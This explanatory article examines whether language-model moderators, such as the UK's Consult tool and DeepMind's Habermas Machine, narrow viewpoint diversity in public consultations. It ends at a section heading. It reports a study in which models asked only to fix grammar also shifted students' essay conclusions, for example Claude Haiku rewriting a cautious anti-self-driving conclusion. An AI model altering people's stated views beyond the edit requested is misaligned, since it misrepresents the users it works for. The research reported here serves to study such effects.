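# Viewpoint diversity in public discussion moderated by large language models

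## What AI moderators do and what viewpoint diversity means

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help run public discussions. They sort the comments that people send to governments, prompt speakers in online meetings, draft statements that a divided group might accept, and summarize thousands of contributions in a page. A language model in any of these roles is an AI moderator. Viewpoint diversity covers how many distinct positions and reasons a discussion contains, how evenly people are spread across them, and how far apart they are. Some researchers fear that AI moderators reduce it, while others think good design can protect or even increase it.

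Between March and June 2025, the UK Department for Work and Pensions asked the public about its plans to reform disability and health benefits and received 47,983 responses. The first of its 17 open questions, which asked what would let people try work without worrying about their benefits, drew 8,090 answers. The department's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) covers them in five sentences and a table of the ten most common themes.

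An AI tool called Consult did the sorting. It first proposes a long list of themes from the answers to a question. Officials merge, split and delete themes, and occasionally keep a rarer one because they think it matters. A language model then assigns themes from the agreed list to each answer. The department credits Consult with this sorting, but not with the five sentences.

The last row of the table for the first question, "Other", holds 2,616 responses, or 32.4%. It combines answers that made an uncommon point with answers that made no real point, so a reader cannot tell how many minority views it contains. A minority view is a position or reason that a small share of participants hold, whoever they are. On the last question, about a scheme that funds support at work, the "Other" row holds 63.8%. A tiny difference in counts can also decide whether a point appears in the five sentences.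 They include a call for clearer benefit rules, which 982 responses made, but not a call for a safety net for people trying a job, which 978 made. The executive summary does mention safety nets.

It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, describes a check in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. In the main phase, they left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers and marked only 4.5% as making a point that no listed theme covered. That second rate was almost identical for respondents with and without a disability. So the agreed lists missed fairly little, and some points ended up in "Other" because the department printed only ten themes per question, which human analysts could also have done.

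The check has weaknesses, though. Reviewers started from Consult's suggestions, which probably raised their agreement with it. When they made changes, they added themes about three times as often as they removed them, so the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. And when the Incubator tested whether the ranking of themes was reliable, it excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of answers, which are the themes that contain minority views.

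### The jobs of an AI moderator

A view can get lost in any of these jobs, not just summarising. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a transit plan that draws 10,000 comments, 200 of them (2%) about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. The summary tool folds those 200 into "community impact" or drops them. In the British consultation, the tenth theme never fell below 2.7%, so a concern of that size would have been grouped under "Other" on all 17 questions.

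An AI moderator can also filter posts by deciding which ones other people see, or in what order. It may mistake bluntness for abuse. It may also rank posts badly. Weinberg imagines a comment that links housing policy to environmental justice but ranks low because it lacks the usual keywords.

An AI facilitator posts messages in a live discussion to invite quiet people to speak, ask for reasons, and move the group along. A view can go unvoiced, for instance when the facilitator closes a topic too early. Some systems also supply arguments that nobody has raised. This makes the discussion look more varied, but participants may adopt the system's version of a view in place of their own.

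An AI moderator can also act as a mediator, drafting a statement meant to express what a group can agree on. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses this role using the Habermas Machine, a research system that writes such statements for participants to approve. The draft can omit a minority view, or include it only in terms so general that nobody could object to them.

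Governments and universities already use several of these functions with real participants:

- Consult is still in limited use. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of manual analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation and describes tests on a small number of live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027. Canada's government likewise used language models on the responses to its AI strategy consultation.
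- Engaged California, a state programme, first asked people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires about recovery. Its director and a co-author wrote in the Miami Herald that more than 900 people left over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options. A statewide round on AI and jobs followed, and Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) gives its dates as 7 May to 2 July, with small-group discussions afterwards. According to Government Technology, a language model lets staff put plain-language questions to the mass of comments, and AI helps to categorise them for the final report. A theme that no official thinks to ask about could slip past the first of these uses.
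- The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions, ideally of 8 to 15 people, without a human moderator in the room. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, count over 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. The software manages the speaking queue and the agenda and privately nudges quiet participants to speak. Language processing picks out the arguments that the group has discussed least, and the nudge can suggest one of them.

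### Four places where variety can shrink

"Less diverse" can refer to what people say, what the record of the discussion contains, what the group decides, or what people believe afterwards. One of these can change without the others. In the British case, people had written their answers before Consult processed them, so the tool could narrow the record, and through it perhaps the eventual decision, but not what people said. A live facilitator might draw out a shy participant whose point is then left out of the final report, which would broaden what people say but not the record. Somebody may also vote for a compromise statement without changing their opinion.

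A finding about one of the four is therefore weak evidence about the others. Experiments in which language models debate each other are even weaker evidence, because they involve no people whose views could be lost.

An AI moderator can damage a discussion through homogenisation or skew. Homogenisation is a fall in viewpoint diversity caused by the moderator, compared with the same discussion without it. Skew is a shift in how much weight each view gets, which can favour a minority or a majority and can happen without a fall in the number of views. Suppose 100 residents comment on a bus service: 60 want later buses, 30 want lower fares and 10 want step-free stops. An AI summary homogenises the discussion if it mentions only later buses and lower fares when a summary made without AI would have kept all three views. It skews the discussion if it mentions all three but spends half its length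 on step-free stops, which only 10 residents wanted.

The comparison in the definition of homogenisation matters because any summary of 8,090 answers covers a narrower range of views than the answers themselves. The harm to attribute to the AI is the loss of range beyond what would have occurred with a competent human team or no moderator.

### Measuring closeness between texts

Nobody can compare thousands of comments by eye, so researchers often turn each text into an embedding: a list of numbers, produced by a language model, that places texts of similar meaning close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two are enough to show the idea. Say a model gives these embeddings to three comments:

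- "The night bus should run later": (4, 3)
- "Please add buses after midnight": (3, 4)
- "My stop needs a ramp": (4, −3)

Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. All three arrows here have length 5. For the two comments about late buses, the similarity is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. It is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28 for the first comment and the ramp comment, and 0 for the second comment and the ramp comment.

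The average similarity over the three pairs is about 0.41. Deleting the ramp comment raises it to 0.96. Such a rise is a common sign that a set of texts has become more alike.

Average similarity has a known weakness as a sign of viewpoint diversity. "The night bus should run later" and "The night bus should not run later" share a topic and nearly all their words, and many models place such sentences close together even though they express opposite views. Average similarity can therefore miss the loss of one side of an argument. It can also rise just because a model has rewritten everyone's comments in the same style.

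### Why variety matters

One reason to care about viewpoint diversity is that varied groups may reason better. Building on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and their cognitive diversity, meaning the different ways in which they represent a problem, search for solutions and predict effects. She holds that diversity matters more than ability when a group solves problems together. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts the defendant's guilt on a vague intuition while the others are ready to convict. His doubt starts a discussion in which each juror notices something the rest had missed, and they end up acquitting.

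When a group averages its members' guesses without discussion, diversity and ability count equally toward its accuracy. The squared error of the group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their guesses, measured as the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose a night bus will carry 10 passengers, and two planners guess 6 and 12. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. Their average guess is 9, and each guess is 3 away from it, so the spread is 9. The group's squared error is therefore 10 − 9 = 1, which is lower than either planner's.

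Landemore concedes that this fails when people share a bias. If the planners guess 13 and 15, the spread is only 1 and the group is off by 4 passengers. The stronger claim, that diversity beats ability, also faces a technical objection. The assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem cannot hold when there are only two options, as when a jury chooses between guilty and not guilty. The film may still fairly show how people find flaws in a case, but the theorem does not prove it.

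The other reason applies even when including more views does not produce better answers. In *Communicative Ethics*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in a practical discussion. That discussion may not in principle exclude anyone able to make a relevant contribution, and participants may accept or reject a claim only because of the better argument. Habermas is writing about how moral norms are justified, and no real consultation meets this standard, but we can use it to explain what goes wrong when a summary drops the 200 people worried about their neighbourhood. The plan concerns them and nobody has answered their objection, which remains a problem even if the plan turns out well.

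The two arguments imply that an AI moderator should protect somewhat different things. Under Landemore's argument, a tenth comment repeating a point adds little, while a single unusual comment may be very valuable. The tenth comment still matters under Habermas's argument, because each person's own yes or no counts.

### Scale, and the trouble with convergence

Governments turn to AI moderators largely because of what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want mass participation, political equality and real deliberation, but their institutions tend to deliver two at the expense of the third. Tessler and colleagues give the standard examples. A large vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but requires little thought. An open online forum lets many people argue, but those with time and organisation dominate. A Deliberative Poll, Fishkin's own format, brings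 a representative sample together for balanced briefings and small-group discussion, but leaves out nearly everyone else.

An AI moderator could ease the trilemma by reading, prompting and drafting at a scale that human staff could not match. But mass deliberation produces far more text than any official or participant can read, so the text has to be compressed. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), argues that every act of compression determines what an institution sees and what disappears. When software does the compressing, part of the old conflict between participation and equality arises in how it selects and summarizes what people said.

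We can't detect the damage by checking whether opinions moved closer together, because good discussion among people also brings them closer. The jury in *Twelve Angry Men* starts divided and ends unanimous, so its diversity, measured by counting verdicts, falls to zero, yet Landemore admires this outcome. Similarly, talking could remove the spread in the planners' guesses by moving both to 10, which eliminates the error, or by moving both to 12, which raises the group's squared error from 1 to 4.

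Tessler and colleagues report that groups using the Habermas Machine were less divided after deliberating than before. That could mean that people understood each other better, or that a fluent draft wore down their objections. A comparison group helps distinguish these explanations. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by video with a human moderator, or use the Stanford platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. This is decent evidence that the platform's automation had no additional influence on what people believed, but it doesn't show whether the three formats brought out the same range of arguments.

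## The case that AI moderators narrow the range of views

The worry starts with how developers build language models. A model learns from text in which some positions are common and others rare, and its developers then tune it toward answers that most people like. When a government asks it for a one-page summary of a discussion, it has to leave something out, probably the points that were rare in its training. If developers also reward it for drafts that participants approve, it learns to avoid whatever divides them. Many forums use the same few models, so the same points go missing in all of them. People who never see their view reflected eventually stop voicing it, so later models learn from text in which it is even rarer.

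Researchers have tested the argument's claims about the model, but its claims about people's views rest mostly on inference. There is almost no direct evidence on whether people fall silent.

### How training narrows a model

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, trace this effect to the training text, which overrepresents English speakers, rich countries and well-off people. They also blame training models to predict the next word, which they argue favours likely continuations over rare ones.

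The claim about training text has decent support. Several studies in the review found that models reflect the assumptions of some cultures and groups much better than others. The claim about prediction is more of an inference. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text perfectly would produce a view found in 2% of that text about 2% of the time, which is no narrower than the text. But a moderator that wrote from memory would still probably leave that view out, because it usually writes only one summary, and the view would have about a 2% chance of appearing in it.

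Tuning can turn a small majority into nearly the only answer. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they will like. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores, while a penalty holds it near where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for where this process ends up:

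new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

A larger β means a weaker penalty, so training favors higher-scoring answers more strongly. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to recommend later buses or lower fares, and raters slightly prefer later buses, scoring that answer 0.1 higher. After training with β = 1, the model recommends later buses about 52% of the time. This rises to 73% with β = 10 and more than 99% with β = 50. The raters' own tastes may add to this effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters preferred familiar text.

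To test the mechanism, Dierking and colleagues also trained three models to favor one side of a value disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. With the simplest training method, imitating the chosen answers, the models soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. They also got worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Outright refusal explained little of the decline. Preference tuning also made the trained side dominant and the other side harder to elicit. Extra training on just identifying which answer expressed a given view restored much of the lost ability.

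This matters for moderation because a model that sorts comments has to recognise views it wouldn't produce itself. But the researchers deliberately trained on one side, and they point out that commercial models learn from a mix of many aims and values. The experiment shows that the mechanism is real, but not how strong it is in ChatGPT or Claude.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and calculated the average distance between them (1 minus the cosine similarity). The average distance was 0.32 before tuning and 0.11 or 0.12 in the two fully tuned versions.

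Preference tuning was only part of the cause. One version lost 62% of its original diversity while learning to imitate worked examples from just two other models, and only another 4% during preference tuning. The other version, which learned from a wider mix of examples, lost 38% during imitation and another 23% during preference tuning. A third set of models was trained directly on rewards, without either stage, and kept 93% of its diversity.

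Some of the narrowing was desirable. On one set of programming problems, most of it came from wrong answers disappearing. That justification is weaker for contested values, where the version with two teachers lost 78% of its range. Its remaining answers still often contradicted each other, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether they reflected different positions or just inconsistency.

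### How narrow models are when they write

The best-known evidence that models sound alike comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They put 100 open-ended requests, based on those of real users, to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

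Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these numbers mean. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it first looked.

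There was also no human comparison. In a fresh sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but people have done so since Heraclitus and might do so just as often. The models' range varied with the prompt. When prompts asked for something less obvious, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

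Two later studies add the missing human comparison by measuring coverage. A summary's coverage is the share of people or opinion groups whose view appears in it. Yang, Wenger and So apply the idea to open-ended writing in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). They randomly split human responses into two equal samples and count a response in the first as covered if at least one text in a comparison set is close to it. The comparison set is either the second human sample or the same number of texts written by a model. The table gives average coverage for five models at two temperature settings, which control how random the models' word choices are.

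| Task | Second human sample | Models, low temperature | Models, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 88.9% | 20.8% | 49.5% |
| Words with unrelated meanings | 89.4% | 22.0% | 55.2% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 88.5% | 39.9% | 53.4% |

The gap was widest for the most unusual human responses. In the fan fiction, for instance, the models more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Each model added to a pool helped less than the one before, and the pooled output never matched a single human sample. All five models were small by current standards, so the best current models may do better, although larger models had no consistent advantage within the families that Yang and colleagues tested.

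Book reviews are closer to consultation responses because they contain opinions. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) used Goodreads reviews of 100 books, all written before people could have used a chatbot to write them. They grouped sentences from human reviews of each book by the point they made, then checked which points appeared in model-written reviews. With the right prompts, some models came close to the full range, but rarer perspectives were still underrepresented. Because those perspectives did appear, this resembles skew more than homogenisation.

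### Five agents in a citizens' assembly

Perhaps models would show more variety if they had to argue with each other. Flechtner (2026) examines this in *The Deliberative Deficit*, using results from DelibSim, a simulation introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?* In each run, five AI agents, each played by a language model, take part in an imaginary citizens' assembly. The topics come from 12 real assemblies and include Swiss healthcare reform, begging in Uppsala and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia.

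The agents rate a list of considerations and rank policy options. They then discuss the topic for two rounds, each seeing everything said so far, and answer the same questions again. Flechtner reports on 11 line-ups drawn from five model families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two of the line-ups mixed families. Each line-up ran five times on each of 12 topics under three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. In the control condition, the agents answered twice with no discussion, which leaves 1,320 runs with discussion. In half of those, the agents were told only to deliberate. In the other half, they were also asked to give reasons, engage with each other's arguments and avoid premature consensus.

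The agents' discussions scored almost as high on discourse quality as those of people in a European deliberative poll. The agents averaged 2.94 on a 0-to-4 scale that measures things like respect and giving reasons, and the people averaged 2.98.

But the agents disagreed far less than people do. Flechtner measures diversity as the average distance between participants' survey answers. People in the 12 real assemblies started at 18.8 and ended at 17.6. The agents started at about 6.5 and ended at 6.8 or 6.9, depending on the prompt. People moved closer together but still finished about two and a half times as far apart as the agents. In the transcripts, agents mostly developed different aspects of a position they already shared and rarely defended incompatible positions.

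The agents also gained little in meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, even when participants disagree on the conclusion. On the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures this with a survey, agents with the fuller prompt improved by 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. The agents did best on the Fremantle bridge, a concrete local question, and got worse on Swiss healthcare and begging. No single topic's result remained statistically significant after correction for testing many topics, so the pattern across topics is only suggestive.

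The agents were alike partly because of the study's design. In most line-ups, the five agents were copies of one model with the same prompt and the randomness turned off, whereas real assemblies recruit people who differ from one another. The mixed line-ups are a fairer comparison, and they started at a distance of about 9.5, half the human figure. The slight rise in the agents' distance is only weak evidence that discussion pushes them apart, because they began so close together that they had little room to converge.

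Flechtner then tried to add the missing variety in a pilot of 60 discussions, on three topics with two models. Flechtner sorted real participants' survey answers on each topic into five clusters, and a language model described each cluster's values. Each agent received one description as its persona. Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but meta-consensus did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, by 0.066, while their agreement about policy hardly changed. People discussing the same topics came to agree more about both, with a larger increase on policy (0.104) than on considerations (0.077). Flechtner concludes that the agents fitted their reasons to their policy preferences, while people did the opposite.

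That conclusion may be too strong. Each agent was prompted to adopt its viewpoint consistently, which could explain why its policy ranking did not change. The pilot also assigned one agent to each cluster, regardless of the cluster's size. On the energy topic, one persona came from a single participant and another from 14, so the pilot gave rare views far more weight than they had in the real assembly. The pilot shows that prompting can make agents start with very different views, but it is weak evidence of how agents with a realistic mix of views would behave.

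### From the model's words to people's words

In all these studies, models give their own answers, whereas a moderator works from what people have written or said. A model whose own answers are conventional could still report other people's views accurately. If asked what bus passengers want, it may never mention step-free stops, but if it receives 100 comments and ten of them ask for such stops, it would have to ignore part of the text it was given to leave them out.

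Flechtner similarly accepts language models as tools that synthesise information, prompt people to reflect or help enforce the rules of a discussion, as long as people still judge the reasons. But Flechtner objects to treating models as participants or as stand-ins for absent people.

The model's narrowness carries over to the discussion it moderates only if the model has some discretion, its choices favour views it would have produced anyway, and the people checking its work fail to restore the missing views. A model has little discretion when it assigns comments to a list of themes that officials have agreed, and much more when it proposes the list or drafts a statement. When reviewers checked Consult, they found few points that the listed themes had missed, which suggests that a supervised model can keep most of what people say.

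*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of how models use their discretion. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised using an expert's feedback on each. The researchers asked three models to revise the same drafts using the same feedback. The models' changes were larger than the students' and went in the same direction, generally toward supporting self-driving cars, whereas the students' small changes went in many directions.

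This happened even when the prompt asked only for better grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that this held only until the country could introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The models also cut pronouns and added adjectives, so the common direction in embeddings may partly reflect a common style, but this edit changed the student's conclusion. A moderator that edited comments this way would skew the record even if it kept everyone's comment.

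Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Among those who had it write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who had no access to a chatbot. Those who had access but used it lightly or not at all wrote essays about as varied as those of people without access. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, so the experiment can't show that heavy use caused the neutrality.

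Sourati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, but the ideas were more similar from person to person. In another, Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food sounded more like Americans. These findings apply fairly directly to a consultation where people use a chatbot to write their comments, since the range of views could shrink before any moderator reads them. They apply less directly to a summary, where the model works from many people's words.

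Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to models gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. A model that sorts public comments might also weigh considerations differently from a human reader, although the reviews in this study were not meant to represent a group's views.

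### Summaries, approval and repetition

Any short summary leaves something out. To find out whether a model drops unusual views more often than a human summarizer would, researchers need to compare summaries with the original comments. Narrow output in other tasks can't establish this.

A more specific danger is that rewarding approval can favor vague statements. Suppose the 100 residents who want later buses (60), lower fares (30) or step-free stops (10) rate two draft statements from 1 to 7. Everybody gives a 5 to "The council should improve the buses". The other draft, which says that step-free stops should come before later buses, gets a 7 from the ten residents who want such stops and a 3 from the other 90, for an average of 3.4. A system that picks the highest average will choose the first draft, which mentions none of the three changes the residents want.

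Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, warns that AI mediation could collapse pluralism by optimising too hard for agreement. Flechtner notes that participants in tests of the Habermas Machine rated its statements highly, but this could mean either that they had worked through their differences or that the system had found wording acceptable enough to everyone. Neither author tests which explanation is correct. Zaghouani also notes that the Habermas Machine took up dissenting views rather than simply siding with the majority, which counts against the crudest version of the worry.

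*Artificial Hivemind* adds some indirect evidence. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from six leading reward models. The scores tracked the average human rating less closely when raters disagreed. A mediator that relied on such scores would be least reliable on divisive questions, where people most want mediation. But these were general-purpose reward models, and one built for mediation might do better.

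Using one model everywhere could make individual mistakes much more serious. Suppose a summary tool misses a certain kind of concern 30% of the time. If five councils use five tools whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all use one tool that makes the same mistake each time, the chance is still 30%. Buying from different companies may help less than it seems, because the models in *Artificial Hivemind* were so similar and Yang and colleagues gained so little by pooling models. But both findings come from models writing freely. Testing the claim properly would require giving several models the same sets of comments and checking whether they leave out the same ones. Local officials who edit the results would also make the councils' mistakes less alike.

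The least tested idea is that people eventually stop voicing views they never see reflected. Sourati and colleagues argue that people may come to treat the framings they keep meeting in AI text as normal, and that this text then feeds back into how everyone writes. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side shifted toward that side in a survey afterwards. This is good evidence that AI text can move opinions within one session, but it doesn't show that a person whose comment was left out of a summary will stay quiet next time. Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies are missing. A direct test would follow the same people through several consultations, show some of them summaries that leave out their point, and record who comes back to make it again.

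## The case that an AI mediator can represent everyone fairly

A language model's own leanings matter less if the system around it lets the participants choose the final text. Supporters of AI mediation therefore have a model draft many statements, predict how each participant would rank them, and use those predicted rankings to elect one. A draft that repeats the most common view in the training text should then lose, unless the group shares that view.

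The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Google DeepMind built it, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

### From five opinions to one statement

A session has up to five participants and takes about 15 minutes per question. It runs as follows:

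1. Each participant says how strongly they agree with a proposal, such as "Voting should be compulsory", and writes a few sentences explaining why.
2. A generative model, which is a language model trained for this task, reads all the opinions and drafts a set of candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. The participants see the top candidates and rank them for real, and the same rule picks a winner.
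5. Each participant writes a critique of the winner. The generative model drafts revised candidates from the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the predicted and real votes take place again.
6. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one, then say again how strongly they agree with the proposal.

The participants never talk to each other. In their 2026 account of the system, Tessler and colleagues say this may make people more willing to share their true feelings, but also gives up the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet.

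The reward model does the work that most affects fairness. It reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and produces a score. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper and its supplement, describes how the developers trained it. Participants ranked four candidates at a time, which gives six pairs, and the model learned to fit their choices to this formula:

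probability of preferring X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

If X scores 2 and Y scores 1 for some participant, the model predicts a 73% chance that this person prefers X.

Special training helped the reward model predict people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general model that received only instructions. Newer models may have closed that gap, but a council that builds a mediator from an ordinary chatbot should still check its predictions before trusting them.

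The designers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. How strongly groups endorsed the statements depended most on the predicted election, so fluent writing alone doesn't explain the statements' appeal.

### How the voting rule treats a minority

Suppose five residents are choosing among three statements about their bus service:

- A: "Run the buses later and leave fares alone."
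- B: "Run later buses at weekends only, and use the money saved to trim fares."
- C: "Cut fares and leave the timetable alone."

Suppose five residents rank three statements. Three rank A over B over C, and the other two rank C over B over A. The Schulze method starts by comparing the statements in pairs, and A wins because it beats both B and C by 3 to 2. A rule that protects the worst-off person instead compares the lowest rank each statement receives, so it selects B, the only statement nobody ranks last. The residents' preferences are the same in both cases, so the aggregation rule alone determines whether the two residents in the minority get a compromise or the statement they like least.

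Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine people vote, and A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest win. A's chain to C, through B, has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6, while B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of 5. A wins because it has the stronger chain in both comparisons.

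According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, the designers chose this method because it resists strategic voting and because near copies of a statement don't distort the result. The second property is useful when a language model writes the candidate statements, since the model can easily produce the same idea in slightly different words. If the five residents voted only for their first choice, a near copy of A could split A's three supporters two to one and leave C tied for first place.

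The system's predecessor handled the choice differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted how strongly each person would agree with each of 16 candidates, then combined those strengths with a formula from welfare economics:

group score = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is one person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight the rule gives to less satisfied people. With α = 0 the formula is a plain average. As α grows, the result comes to depend only on the least satisfied person. Economists call this limit Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule instead multiplies all n people's scores together and takes the nth root.

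Suppose each of the five residents rates their favourite statement 7, B 4, and their last choice 1. The rules then give these group scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | A |
| Root of the product (α = 1) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | B |
| Least satisfied person (α = ∞) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | B |

If everybody rated B at 5, B would also win under the plain average, because 5 is more than 4.6. A would still win under the Schulze method, since nobody's ranking would have changed. Averaging can therefore select a compromise that most people rank below another option. But it treats one person's 5 as equal to another's, which Tessler and colleagues call questionable, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike an option. The later system uses rankings, which leave less room for exaggeration.

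Bakker and colleagues tested all three rules on real groups. They expected the statement chosen under each rule to score best by that rule's own standard, but it did not. The only difference that clearly exceeded chance was the opposite of what they expected. The lowest rating in a group was higher for statements chosen for the highest average than for statements chosen to protect the least satisfied person. The researchers think that choosing by average had already raised the lowest ratings, which left the other rules little to add.

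This null result shows that the voting example applies only when the candidates include both an A and a B. If all 16 are mild compromises, every voting rule will pick something similar, and if all 16 are versions of A, no rule can help the two residents who want lower fares.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build fairness into how the statement is written. They represent each participant with a language model that has, for example, that person's opinion in its prompt. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a statement gives that person's score for it. The system searches for the statement whose lowest score is highest. If one draft scores 0.2 for the majority and 0.02 for the minority, and another scores 0.06 for both, the system prefers the second.

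In their tests, this search served the worst-off participant better than the Habermas Machine did. However, the method scores a statement by how likely a model standing in for the person would be to write it. How likely people are to write a statement may differ from how much they agree with it, so the method still needs a trial in which participants rate the statements themselves.

Blair and Larson also work out a fair lottery. If three residents care only about A and two care only about C, the lottery picks A with 60% probability and C with 40%. Those odds maximise the product of everyone's expected satisfaction, and no subgroup could do better by reassigning its proportional share of the probability. Unlike majority voting, the lottery gives the minority a chance. But a group that needs one statement draws only once, so whoever loses the draw gets nothing.

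### What happened when people used it

The 2022 study recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 small groups. When a question divided the group, the system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% when the same language model wrote without the selection step.

To test whether each person's opinion affected the statement, the researchers also left out one or two of the five opinions without telling the group. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same as the others did. The system was therefore responding to the particular people in the group, not just writing something anyone would like. The gap is small, though. Someone whose opinion was left out may still find the statement fairly acceptable, so high approval is weak evidence that the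 statement reflects everyone's opinion.

The 5,734 participants in the *Science* paper by Tessler and colleagues preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. The lead was modest, as Zaghouani puts the share who preferred them at just over 56%. The human mediators were also untrained, having been drawn from the same pool as the participants. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional facilitator. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes.

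In the study, participants who only read each other's opinions, with no mediator, did not converge. Learning what the majority thought therefore doesn't by itself explain why the mediated groups ended up less divided. According to the LessWrong explainer, human mediators increased agreement about as much as the AI did, so there is no sign that the AI narrowed people's beliefs more than an untrained human mediator would have.

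In surveys afterwards, participants said they had affected the outcome most of the time and almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their view. This is evidence against crude coercion, though people may not notice subtler influence.

Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* describes how the researchers then repeated the exercise with the Sortition Foundation, in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people that matched the makeup of the UK population. The main findings held. This matters because the system had learned from people on an online research platform, few of whom were over 65. But the assembly had no power over policy, so it can't show how people would behave with something at stake.

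#### How much weight the minority received

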